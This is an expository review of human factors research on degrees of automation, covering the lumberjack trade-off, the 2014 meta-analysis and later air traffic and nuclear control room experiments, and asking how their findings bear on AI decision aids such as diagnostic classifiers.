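# Degree of automation and AI decision aids: which findings from human factors research carry over

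## Dividing a decision between a person and a machine

Human factors research is the study of how people work with equipment. One of its oldest subjects is function allocation, the division of a task between a person and a machine. Much of the evidence comes from cockpits, air traffic control and industrial control rooms. The best-known result is that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. AI decision aids, which supply information, an assessment or a recommendation to a person who decides, now bring the same kind of division into other work. Examples include diagnostic classifiers, risk scores and language-model assistants. Whether the older result holds for them depends first on which part of the decision the system takes over.

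When a physician treats a patient with a fever and a fast pulse, a computer can help at four points. It can flag abnormal readings. It can combine the readings and offer a diagnosis, such as a bloodstream infection. It can recommend a treatment, such as a particular antibiotic. With an automated infusion pump, it can also deliver the drug. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave these stages of automation the names that most later work uses: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The stages are largely independent. For example, a hospital can have software make the diagnosis and leave the treatment wholly to the physician, or it can let the physician diagnose and have software choose the treatment.

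The level of automation is how much of the work the machine does within a stage. In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) used an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions as an example, and merged the four stages into two for simplicity.

| | Assessing the situation | Deciding what to do |
|---|---|---|
| High level | Shows only the aircraft most likely to be a threat | Makes the decision: "climb" |
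| Low level | Shows all nearby aircraft | Offers options: climb, or turn left |

Comparing autopilots with AI advice requires a broad definition of automation. Under one widely accepted definition, which *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) traces to Charles Billings, automation controls a function or task without human intervention. A program that suggests a diagnosis would hardly qualify. *Attention and automation*, by Young and Stanton, uses a broader definition from 1997, under which a machine, usually a computer, performs a function that a person used to perform. The diagnostic program meets this definition because it now weighs the symptoms, even though a person still makes the decision.

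### From the Fitts list to levels

The four stages grew out of a simpler idea. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote a report for the planners of American air traffic control, *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*. The report listed 11 abilities, sorted by whether people or machines seemed better at them. People seemed better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines seemed better at responding fast and with controlled force, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which included computation), and doing many things at once.

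Taken literally, the Fitts list implies that each function should go to the person or the machine, whichever performs it better. Fitts and his co-authors qualified this comparison by limiting it to "present-day machines" and adding that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Their caution was wise, because the list credits people with perceiving patterns, which programs that read medical images also do.

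De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, cite a 1997 review in which the list was still the most widely used technique of its kind. They defend it as a rough theory of what designers do: people automate the tasks that a machine does better than a person, and automating other tasks makes little sense. Its critics Sidney Dekker and David Woods object to the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". They argue that a machine that takes over part of a job also changes the rest of it. Once software supplies a diagnosis, for example, the physician has the new task of judging whether the software is right. The Fitts list does not include that task, where most of the trouble with decision aids arises.

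A second weakness is that the list encourages assigning each task entirely to the human or to the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) describes this older practice and contrasts it with intermediate levels that keep the operator involved. The most influential set of such levels came from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The ten levels below are paraphrased from the version that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000 and Gawron reprints.

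| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in a limited time |
| 7 | Acts on its own and always informs the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts on its own and informs the person only on request |
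| 9 | Acts on its own and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts on its own and ignores the person |

An aid that recommends a single antibiotic is at level 4. From level 5 upwards the computer also carries out the action, so the scale combines choosing and acting, which the four stages separate. The scale also has no level for a system that only names the disease. Many AI aids only assess, which is the practical reason for preferring stages when the subject is AI advice. Thomas Sheridan did not regard the levels as finished. A text by Ben Shneiderman on the STS Roundtable site quotes Sheridan's comment from 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

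### Degree of automation

Other researchers drew up other scales, such as the five levels Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris used in 1995, which run from no automation through "decision support" to full automation. Comparing results across such different experiments requires a way to tell which of two systems is more automated. Wickens uses the degree of automation for this, and he and three co-authors applied it in a 2014 meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier experiments). The measure rests on three postulates. The first two are that, with everything else equal, a higher level counts as more automation and so does a later stage. The third, which follows from them, is that a system with both higher levels and more or later stages counts as more automated.

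In the simplest case, where each system automates one stage, a pair of numbers (*s*, *l*) can describe a system, where *s* is the stage and *l* is the level. System B has a higher degree of automation than system A if neither number is smaller for B than for A and at least one is larger. This definition ranks systems, with unaided manual work at the bottom, but it does not measure the distances between them, so nobody can say that one system is twice as automated as another.

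Some pairs of systems have no ranking at all. Suppose a hospital is choosing between these two:

| Stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | None | None |
| Analysing information | High: gives one firm diagnosis | None |
| Selecting a decision | None | Low: lists every treatment the guidelines allow |
| Carrying it out | None | None |

System A has the higher level and system B the later stage, so the postulates rank them in opposite orders. Adding stage and level scores does not settle the ranking. Suppose the stages are numbered 1 to 4, a low level is worth 1 and a high level is worth 2. System A then scores 2 + 2 = 4 and system B scores 3 + 1 = 4. If a high level is worth 3 instead, A scores higher, 5 to 4. If the levels keep their original values and each stage counts double, B scores higher, 7 to 6. All three scorings preserve the order of the stages and the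 order of the levels, and they differ only in how much a step is worth, which no one has measured.

The problem did not arise in the 2014 meta-analysis, because none of its experiments compared two systems of this kind. It is harder to avoid with AI decision aids. A classifier that gives a confident diagnosis but leaves the choice of treatment open closely resembles system A. Researchers can rank it against a weaker classifier, or against one that also prescribes treatment, but not against every other aid a hospital might buy.

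### What the experiments measure

Routine performance is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works as intended. For the physician and the diagnostic program, it could be the share of patients who get the right diagnosis. Return-to-manual performance is how well the person does the task alone after the automation stops, such as when the hospital's software is down.

A decision aid can also fail by giving a wrong answer while it keeps running, and the physician may have no sign that the answer is wrong. Performance under wrong advice differs from return-to-manual performance, although writers on automation often use "failure" for both. Wickens and his three co-authors used return-to-manual performance only for complete breakdowns and counted following wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness. This distinction matters when applying their result to AI, because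 AI aids more commonly make occasional errors while running normally than stop working.

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of the current state of the task and where it is heading. Endsley divides it into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Some researchers measure it by asking people about the state of the task. In an air traffic experiment that Wickens describes, controllers had to answer questions about details such as a given flight's relative altitude. Other researchers infer it from mistakes, which is less direct. A physician who prescribes based on a program's false diagnosis may have lost track of the patient's condition, or may know the readings well but trust the program more.

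Workload is the mental effort that a task demands of a person. Experimenters measure it by asking people to rate it on a questionnaire, or by giving them a second task and seeing how much capacity they have left for it. A lower workload is not always better. Young and Stanton treat workload as a balance between what the task demands and what the operator can give. In work from 1987 that Gawron summarises, Earl Wiener saw fatigue as the danger of fully manual systems and boredom as a danger of fully automatic ones. Workload can also affect situation awareness, because a person whom automation relieves of one task can turn to another and may then miss what happens in the first.

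### Complacency and automation bias

When an aid is usually right, the person using it can become complacent, which is a fault in monitoring: they check the system less than its reliability warrants. They can also show automation bias, a fault in what they conclude or do, by following wrong advice from the aid or missing a problem because it did not flag one. A physician who uses a diagnostic program and stops opening patients' charts may be complacent for months without harm, as long as the program is right. Another physician may check properly and still show automation bias, by reading the chart, seeing that it does not fit the program's diagnosis, and deferring to the program anyway.

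Complacency and automation bias overlap, and researchers draw the line between them in different places. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, separate them by the kind of error the machine makes. Incorrect advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. The physician who overlooks an infection because no alarm sounded is therefore complacent, though the broader definition also counts this as automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, note that research had usually treated the two separately, and propose a single model for both, based on attention. They find that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, as happens on a busy ward.

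The words "than its reliability warrants" are important in the definition of complacency. Suppose a program errs in one case out of 200 and each check takes two minutes. Checking every case then takes an average of 400 minutes per error found. That is worthwhile if the error would kill a patient. If it would only send a needless reminder letter, skipping most of the checks is sensible, and a person who misses the error as a result has not been complacent. A missed error is therefore weak evidence of complacency unless one also knows how often the aid errs and how much harm an error does.

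### Three positions

Researchers take three positions on whether the older findings extend to AI decision aids. The first is that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but leads to larger losses when the automation fails, especially once the system starts to select the decision. Wickens compares this to felling trees, where the taller tree falls harder. Critics of that view hold that degree of automation predicts little about how skilled people perform in realistic work. A third group sets aside degree of automation and judges AI advice by joint accuracy, meaning whether the person accepts correct advice, rejects wrong advice, and so decides better with the aid than either the person or the AI would alone.

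## The case that more automation brings larger losses when it fails

Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist at University College London, described the problem behind this position in her short 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that automation makes the operator's job harder and more essential, contrary to what many engineers expected. Operators need extra skill to understand the automation, yet they lose skill because they seldom do the task themselves. Their workload falls for most of the day but often rises when something goes wrong. Researchers still build on this work, and the editorial *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics* introduces a collection of articles for the paper's fortieth anniversary.

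Later researchers added that the amount of automation matters. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, restates what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to know the critical facts and be able to take over when they must. Wickens's lumberjack effect is similar, but Wickens uses "more" to mean a higher degree of automation, while Endsley also counts automation that runs for longer or covers a longer sequence of tasks. She includes reliability too, so on her account improving the automation makes people less likely to be able to take over from it.

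Neither denies that automation is useful. Wickens and his three co-authors remark in their 2014 meta-analysis that automation in use almost always performs better than an unaided person or saves work, because otherwise people wouldn't install it.

### How people lose track

Suppose a hospital starts using a program that recommends antibiotics. Before, the physician had to read each chart closely, because choosing a drug meant knowing the patient's allergies, test results and kidney function. The program is usually right, so she sensibly spends less time on charts and more on other work, and she knows less about each patient. One night the software goes down. She has to choose drugs for twenty patients whose cases she knows only in outline, and she has not chosen drugs unaided for months.

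Researchers say that a person who has lost situation awareness, and who may also have lost skill, is out of the loop. People can lose track of a situation within minutes, while skill fades over weeks or months. Most laboratory experiments last a few hours, so they are better at detecting lost awareness than lost skill. Wickens and his co-authors add that people can also lose track of the automation itself, as when pilots do not know which mode their flight computer is in.

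Wickens and his co-authors use the generation effect to explain why it matters so much whether the machine selects the decision. This is a finding from memory research that people remember something better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. A physician who has to pick the drug must first work out what is wrong with the patient. If she only approves a drug the machine has picked, she can skip that work and may not notice that she has.

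People are also bad at noticing that they have lost track of a situation. Noticing would limit the damage, because people who feel unsure usually act cautiously and look for more information. Endsley cites her 2020 meta-analysis of 37 studies, in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness were very weakly related to objective measures of it.

Part of this case has long had experimental support. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes early laboratory work in which Wickens and Colin Kessel showed that operators removed from control of a system reacted more slowly and less accurately. Professionals are affected too. Gawron counted 26 automation-related accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding what the automation was doing. But the early experiments compared automation with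 no automation, and accident counts omit the flights that automation made safer, so neither can show that more automation does more harm than less. Showing that requires varying the degree of automation on one task and then taking the automation away.

### An experiment with three aids

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied 56 engineering students in Berlin as they supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part of the system by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

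The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without help. A second had an aid that diagnosed the fault. A third had an aid that also listed the actions to take, which the students then carried out. The fourth had an aid that gave the diagnosis and the list and, once the student confirmed them, carried out all the actions itself.

After a day of training, the students worked through five blocks of 40 minutes with six faults in each. Everyone worked without an aid in the first block. The three groups with aids used them in blocks two to four and worked without them in the fifth. Near the end of the fourth block, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis for one additional fault. The students knew that the aids were not perfect, because the researchers had told them to check each diagnosis.

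| | No aid | Diagnosis | Diagnosis and advice | Diagnosis, advice and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, blocks 2 to 4 | 91% | About 100% | About 100% | About 100% |
| Time to identify a fault | Slower than with an aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time with oxygen out of range | Longer than with an aid | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who got the additional fault wrong | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

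In routine operation, the results fit the trade-off well. All the aids helped, and the one that also carried out actions helped most and reduced the students' workload most.

Manzey and colleagues found only weak signs, by their own account, that more automation brings larger losses when it fails. In the fifth block, when everyone was working alone again, the three groups that had lost their aids did not differ significantly in how many faults they diagnosed correctly. They identified faults faster than in the first block, probably because they had practised. A loss appeared on only one of the three measures, the time that oxygen spent out of range. Students whose aids had diagnosed or advised were now better at this than at the start, while students whose aid had also acted were slightly worse. The researchers combined the first two of these groups and compared them with the third, and the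 difference was significant (p < .05).

The students with the most automated aid may have been out of practice, which is a simpler explanation than lost situation awareness. For two hours they had left the oxygen controls to the machine, while the others had kept working them by hand, and operating those controls was the only thing on which they did worse.

The wrong diagnosis tests the mechanism directly, though it is a separate matter from a breakdown. If people go wrong because they sample less information, the 18 students who followed the bad diagnosis should have skipped their checks, but only seven had. The other 11 opened every reading needed to expose the error and still ordered the wrong repair. Students who caught the error had slowed down and spent longer on each reading, while those who missed it had kept to their usual pace. The explanation therefore needs another step, because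 a person can look at the right information without taking it in.

The faults that were hardest to check did support the sampling account somewhat. To verify them, students had to try out controls as well as open readings, and the group with the most automated aid completed fewer of these steps. For easier faults, the degree of automation did not affect how thoroughly students checked.

A higher degree of automation does not always make people check less. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bernd Lorenz and his co-authors used a similar task. One of their aids recommended actions, and another carried them out unless the operator vetoed them in time. People with the second aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and did better after it broke down. Time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret. It is still a problem for the simple version of the position,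 because it suggests that checking is what protects people, and that the degree of automation matters only insofar as it discourages checking.

### Pooling 18 experiments

An experiment with 14 people in each group can't settle much by itself. For their meta-analysis, Wickens and his co-authors, including Manzey and Onnasch, searched the literature from 1990 onwards and found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation.

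Wickens and his co-authors pooled the experiments using ranks, because the original papers rarely gave effect sizes and so they could not average those, as is usual. They first ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at 0. They then ranked the same conditions by outcome, such as performance, giving two conditions different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. Finally, they calculated how well the two rankings agreed in each experiment, using a statistic called Kendall's tau, and averaged the taus.

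Kendall's tau runs from −1 to +1. To calculate it, take every possible pair of conditions and ask whether the one with more automation also has the better outcome. Let *C* be the number of pairs where it does and *D* the number where it has the worse outcome. If no two conditions share a rank, tau is (*C* − *D*) divided by the number of pairs. Ties require a correction:

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N* × *M*)

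Here *N* is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation and *M* is the number of pairs that differ in outcome.

The Berlin experiment, for example, had four conditions, which make six pairs. On routine performance, the aid that acted came first, the two other aids tied, and manual work came last. More automation therefore went with better performance in five pairs and the sixth was a tie, so tau is 5 / √(6 × 5), or .91. Return-to-manual performance covers only the three groups that had lost an aid, which make three pairs. The group whose aid had acted did worse than the other two, which tied, so tau is −2 / √(3 × 2), or −.82. Both values match the published ones.

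The second figure shows that the method doesn't account for the size of a loss. The experimenters found a slight loss on one of three measures and called it weak, but it scores −.82 on a scale that ends at −1. A catastrophic loss with the same pattern of statistical significance would get the same score.

These are the averages for the four main outcomes:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | As predicted | Little or no effect | Opposite |
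|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

All four averages are in the direction the position predicts, and Wickens and his co-authors concluded that their results "fairly conclusively confirm the lumberjack hypothesis". Their best evidence is probably a comparison within experiments. In the published table, eight experiments have a tau for both routine and return-to-manual performance. The routine figure is higher in seven, and both are zero in the eighth. This is a fairly modest finding, though, because it would also occur if an aid helped while it worked and did no harm when it stopped, as seems to be the case in three of the seven.

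The mechanism also has some support. Seven experiments have figures for both situation awareness and return-to-manual performance. More automation went with losses on both measures in three of them and with no loss on either in another three. The one exception (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) had the largest possible return-to-manual loss (−1) but no effect on situation awareness.

But the figures for situation awareness include following wrong advice, so they partly measure something else. The Berlin experiment of 2012 has a tau of −.71 on this outcome. Tau takes that value, −3 / √(6 × 3), if manual work ranks first and all three aids tie behind it. The students with aids followed wrong advice about equally often whichever aid they had. If that is where the figure comes from, it shows that having an aid reduced awareness, but not whether a higher degree of automation reduced it further.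 Including the manual condition can inflate the routine figures in the same way. An experiment in which a weak and a strong aid beat manual work equally still has a tau of .82.

The statistical evidence is weaker than "conclusively" suggests. The p-value of .03 for the return-to-manual result comes from a one-tailed test, which can only detect an effect in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about .06. The workload result is weaker than its published p-value of .056 suggests, because with 12 experiments, the published t-value of −1.284 corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11.

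The return-to-manual average also depends heavily on two experiments by the same three people, the Berlin study of 2012 and the one that Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey published the year before. Without them, the average shrinks from −.34 to −.17 across the remaining seven experiments, with a one-tailed p of about .14. It is still negative, but too weak to count as confirmation. There is much more evidence that automation improves routine performance.

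The participants in these experiments were also mostly students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. Wickens and his co-authors saw no sign that expertise made a difference, but three experiments were unlikely to reveal one, and critics of the position emphasize skilled operators.

### The stage boundary

The most influential result of the meta-analysis came when Wickens and his co-authors asked why some experiments showed the trade-off much more strongly than others. They picked out the six in which the degree of automation crossed from analysing information to selecting an action. In these six, the average tau was .68 for routine performance, against .51 overall, and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, against −.34 overall.

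Endsley and Kiris had earlier favoured medium levels of automation, which seemed to give much of the benefit while keeping people involved. Wickens and his co-authors found no degree of automation below which the benefit came without some loss when the automation failed. They therefore advised designers to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever it matters that they can take over. This would be important for AI because the main danger would be in letting a program prescribe an action, while letting it diagnose a problem would be fairly safe.

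Only two of the six experiments, the same two Berlin studies, have return-to-manual data in the published table, so there is very little evidence behind the figure of −.90. Their taus are −.82 and −1, which average −.91. The other four experiments contribute only to the routine figure. The six routine entries in the table average about .74 rather than .68, so Wickens and his co-authors may have calculated that figure slightly differently. The sharp rise in losses at the stage boundary is therefore a finding from one research group.

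In the 2012 experiment, students performed alike after losing the aid that diagnosed and after losing the aid that also advised, so the experiment does not place the loss at that boundary either. They performed worse after losing the aid that carried out the actions. Taken alone, this experiment suggests that people can receive recommendations without much harm as long as they still act on them themselves, which is how most AI decision aids work.

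Kendall's tau is also the wrong measure for this claim. It measures how consistently more automation goes with a worse outcome, with values closer to −1 meaning a more consistent ordering, but not how far performance drops. Wickens and his co-authors acknowledge that they cannot tell from their ranks whether the trade-off is linear. For the same reason, the ranks cannot be used to establish the supposed boundary at which losses become much steeper.

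The stage boundary may still be right. The argument from the generation effect is reasonable, and experiments comparing status displays with recommendations when the advice is wrong provide other evidence. But as a claim about what happens after a breakdown, the stage boundary was a promising hypothesis in 2014 that other researchers still needed to test.

### Air traffic control experiments since then

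A group at the University of Western Australia has since run larger experiments using a simulation of air traffic control. Participants watch aircraft cross a map and have to spot pairs that will come too close, which controllers call conflicts. They resolve a conflict by changing one aircraft's altitude.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues gave each of 204 students one of two aids. The lower-degree aid highlighted every pair of aircraft that were at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass safely, so the student still had to judge which ones needed action. The higher-degree aid found and resolved the conflicts by itself. The three half-hour scenarios contained 30 conflicts in total, and both aids missed the same six.

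Students with the higher-degree aid took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that it missed, though the two groups still resolved about the same share of them (p = .14). The effect on time is moderate (d = .46), and with 102 people in each group, it is better evidence than anything in the Berlin experiments. Whether a 12-second delay matters depends on how much warning there is. It might matter in a control tower but would not for a physician choosing an antibiotic.

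Griffiths and colleagues call this return-to-manual performance, but they use the term more loosely than the meta-analysis did. Their automation missed a conflict but kept handling the others, with no sign that anything was wrong. The students had to notice the failure before they could respond, and noticing it may have taken most of the 12 seconds. The experiment also compares an aid that highlights with one that acts, so unlike the Berlin experiment, it cannot separate the effect of having the aid choose an action from the effect of having it carry the action out.

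The experiment also tested a common explanation for the losses, that automation leaves people with so little to do that their attention drifts. Every three minutes the students rated their workload, fatigue, engagement and trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. They missed more conflicts when their workload was high, whereas drifting attention should have made them miss more when it was low. With both aids, for each point that a student's workload rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next conflict that the automation missed. Overload looks like the greater danger here, and more automation generally reduces workload.

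The same group got a more troublesome result in another experiment. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people with much the same two aids in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, but the automation failed only once. Some participants had only the highlighting, some only the automatic resolution, and some both. For those with both, either the automatic resolution failed alone or the two failed together.

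| Aid | What failed | Share who missed the conflict, against automatic resolution only |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Both | Automatic resolution | 8 points lower |

Contrary to the trade-off, participants here did far worse when the less automated aid failed than when the more automated one did. Bowden and colleagues think that participants had come to rely on the highlighting to direct their attention. When an aid marks where to look, people also have reason to think there is nothing to see in the places it leaves unmarked. People whose aircraft moved out of the way automatically had no such marks and may have kept scanning the whole map.

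This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier one from the same laboratory, where the lower-degree aid had the advantage. The number of failures may explain the difference. Students who saw the highlighting miss six conflicts in an hour and a half had reason to keep looking for themselves, while people who had never seen it fail did not. No experiment has yet tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, people's experience of an aid's errors can matter more than its degree of automation. An AI program that marks suspicious spots on a scan, a low-degree aid by any ranking, would then be less safe than its degree of automation suggests.

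The last row of the table is useful to designers because it shows that a higher degree of automation did less damage when the system also displayed the information behind its actions. When people had both aids and the highlighting stayed reliable, they noticed the failure of the automatic resolution 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had automatic resolution alone.

### Why AI might make the losses larger

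Endsley argues that all of this applies even more strongly to AI, which is a form of automation aimed at perception and thinking. Machine learning changes how engineers produce the machine's behaviour, but a person still has to oversee the system and make up for its mistakes. As long as that is the person's job, the old problems of lost skill, added complexity and reduced situation awareness should remain.

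She gives several reasons to expect worse problems with AI. It works in a wider range of circumstances than older automation and at a higher level, so the automation conundrum implies that people will lose more situation awareness. AI is also harder to understand, because users can in principle learn the rules of ordinary automation but have to guess from experience how a machine learning system behaves, and their guesses can go out of date when the system changes. AI advice also influences the judgement that should correct it, since people tend to start from the recommendation and then look for information that supports it. This makes the person a less independent check than their formal role suggests.

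The paper's description of AI is dated. Endsley wrote that the ChatGPT of early 2023 could only rephrase information in its database and predict likely next words, and she concluded that AI was "still not that intelligent". Her argument about losses does not depend on this. If anything, it gets stronger as AI improves, because the conundrum implies that people will be least prepared to take over from the most capable systems.

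Even so, the most capable systems are not necessarily the most dangerous. Wickens and his co-authors recommend weighing the benefit of automation against the harm from a failure multiplied by the probability of failure. Suppose a physician treats 90 patients in 100 correctly with a modest aid, and 80 while it is down. With a more automated aid, the figures are 95 and 65. Performance drops further when the more automated aid fails, but that aid still gives better results overall unless the aids are down more than a quarter of the time. If each is down 1 percent of the time, physicians treat 94.7 patients in 100 correctly with the more automated aid and 89.9 with the modest one.

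The comparison reverses if errors during an outage do much more harm than ordinary errors. If they do 50 times as much, perhaps because the software tends to fail during emergencies, the modest aid is better once outages exceed about 0.7 percent of the time. One therefore cannot use the trade-off to decide how much to automate without also knowing how often the automation fails and how much harm its failures do. A more reliable AI fails less often but, if Endsley is right, each failure causes a larger loss. The first effect could easily outweigh the second.

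Much of the evidence behind Endsley's predictions comes from machines that carry out actions. To support the claim that people fail to notice their own loss of awareness, for example, she cites a study of Tesla drivers by Sina Nordhoff and colleagues, in which 46 percent of drivers believed that the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 percent reported more complacency and 21 percent reported relying on it too much. These are self-assessments, which her own meta-analysis gives reason to distrust. An autopilot also steers the car, so it is much closer to the Berlin aid that carried out its own repairs than to a program that suggests a diagnosis.

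The difference matters because the mechanism mostly applies to processes that keep running. A driver or controller builds up a picture of the situation over minutes, and a sudden failure leaves no time to rebuild it. A radiologist opening a new scan has no such picture to lose. If the AI is down, she starts the case from the beginning, as she did before the hospital had it, and can usually take as long as she needs. She can still lose skill over time, which is the part of Bainbridge's argument that experiments lasting a few hours are least able to test.

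## The case that degree of automation predicts little in skilled work

Critics of the trade-off doubt that results from experiments on students carry over to people who do complex work for a living. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning asked their field to consider abandoning levels of automation. They drew on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of industrial control, in which human factors models had predicted little about how operators performed.

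### Professionals in the meta-analysis

Jamieson and Skraaning went back to the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis and picked out the four whose participants were not students. They added a control room experiment of their own that they had not yet published. The table gives Kendall's tau for each experiment, and a dash means there is no figure.

| Participants | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
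|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel routing drones, outside their own field | −.82 | – | – | 0 |
| Military personnel in a futuristic scenario | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | +1 | – | – | – |
| Licensed nuclear operators (added) | 0 | – | 0 | +1 |

Ten of the 12 taus from the first four experiments are zero, including three for secondary tasks that the table above leaves out. The other two, both measured while the automation was working, show that the pilots did better with more automation and the drone planners did worse.

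For routine performance, the four experiments average about .05, against .51 for all 16 experiments that have a figure. The other 12 average about .66. This is the critics' best evidence, because it concerns the half of the trade-off that seemed well established, that more automation improves routine performance as long as it works. In the meta-analysis, this holds reliably for students but in only one of the four experiments with other participants.

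The table is much less informative about losses. It gives a return-to-manual figure only for the air traffic controllers, and leaving that figure out would change the average for that outcome only from −.34 to −.38. The critics can fairly say that the meta-analysis contains almost no evidence of larger losses among professionals, but it also contains almost none against such losses.

Many of the zeros may also be due to small samples. Because the ranks depend on statistical significance, an experiment with few participants tends to score zero even if there is a real effect. The drone experiment had six participants, and the futuristic one had three at each level of automation. Endsley points out that both trended in the direction the trade-off predicts (p = .16 and p = .07). The 20 air traffic controllers also tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable (p = .14).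 None of these results is significant, so together they are at most a hint of the trade-off.

### The control room experiment

The critics also ran an experiment that was far more realistic than most. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested eight licensed crews of three in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's control room and the plant's behaviour. The crews used a computerised procedure system, which helps operators work through the steps of a procedure. Each crew completed four scenarios, one by hand and three with increasing degrees of automation.

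Every scenario began with a test of the pressure relief valves that took about half an hour. The test opened and closed 16 small pilot valves. One failed, leaving the relief valve it controlled stuck open, and the procedure system could not go on to its next step. The crew was supposed to notice and close a separate block valve to stop the flow. The experimenters then added another disturbance, such as a leak or a pump failure, that brought the relief system into use. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which activated the relief system again and exposed the same fault. A crew that did not stop the flow risked a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.

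Jamieson and Skraaning measured the crews' workload and how quickly and how well the crews dealt with the fault. To measure situation awareness, they had the operators rate the importance of eight process parameters after each scenario, and compared these ratings with plant experts' ratings.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how crews handled the fault. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation (p = .01), whereas the routine-failure trade-off implies that it should fall. The trend accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in situation awareness scores.

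### Five objections and the answers to them

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, four of the researchers behind the trade-off, replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They welcomed the use of professionals but raised five objections to the experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In 2024, Endsley sided with Wickens on four of the five objections.

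The most serious objection is that the fault was a stuck valve in the plant, while the procedure system worked as its designers intended. A working aid that helps crews manage faults might well make them better at dealing with a stuck valve. Endsley disagrees with Wickens on this point because she thinks the situation represents many real automation failures. It does represent one kind, since the procedure system reached a state it could not handle and stopped, leaving the crew to continue. Skraaning and Jamieson later drew up a taxonomy of automation failures to show how varied such cases are. But the system here never recommended a wrong step or disappeared from the screen.

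Jamieson and Skraaning also classified the performance result from this experiment inconsistently, listing it under routine performance in 2018 and presenting it as performance under failure in 2020. The objection therefore holds against their broader conclusion. Their crews coped equally well with a faulty plant at every degree of automation, but the experiment does not show how they would have coped with a faulty aid.

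Wickens and colleagues also object that the study did not measure routine performance, as Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged in their article. Although the dispute is mainly about losses, this gap matters because a routine measure would have shown whether the automation helped the crews at all. If the highest degree of automation hardly changed how they worked, there is no reason to expect it to leave them unprepared.

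The third objection is to the measure of situation awareness. An operator can know that the state of a valve is important without knowing whether the valve is open, and the questionnaire tested only the first kind of knowledge. Wickens and colleagues add that general knowledge of the plant could produce a good score. Endsley also objects to the timing, because operators may have worked out what had happened by the end of a scenario, even if they were confused when it mattered.

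Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the valve fault recurred throughout each scenario, so operators were not looking back at one isolated event. They also accuse their critics of a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis accepted indirect measures of situation awareness. That is true, but weak evidence in the meta-analysis does not make their own evidence stronger. The questionnaire result is too indirect to show that automation made the crews more aware of the plant's condition, so it does not contradict the trade-off as clearly as Jamieson and Skraaning claim.

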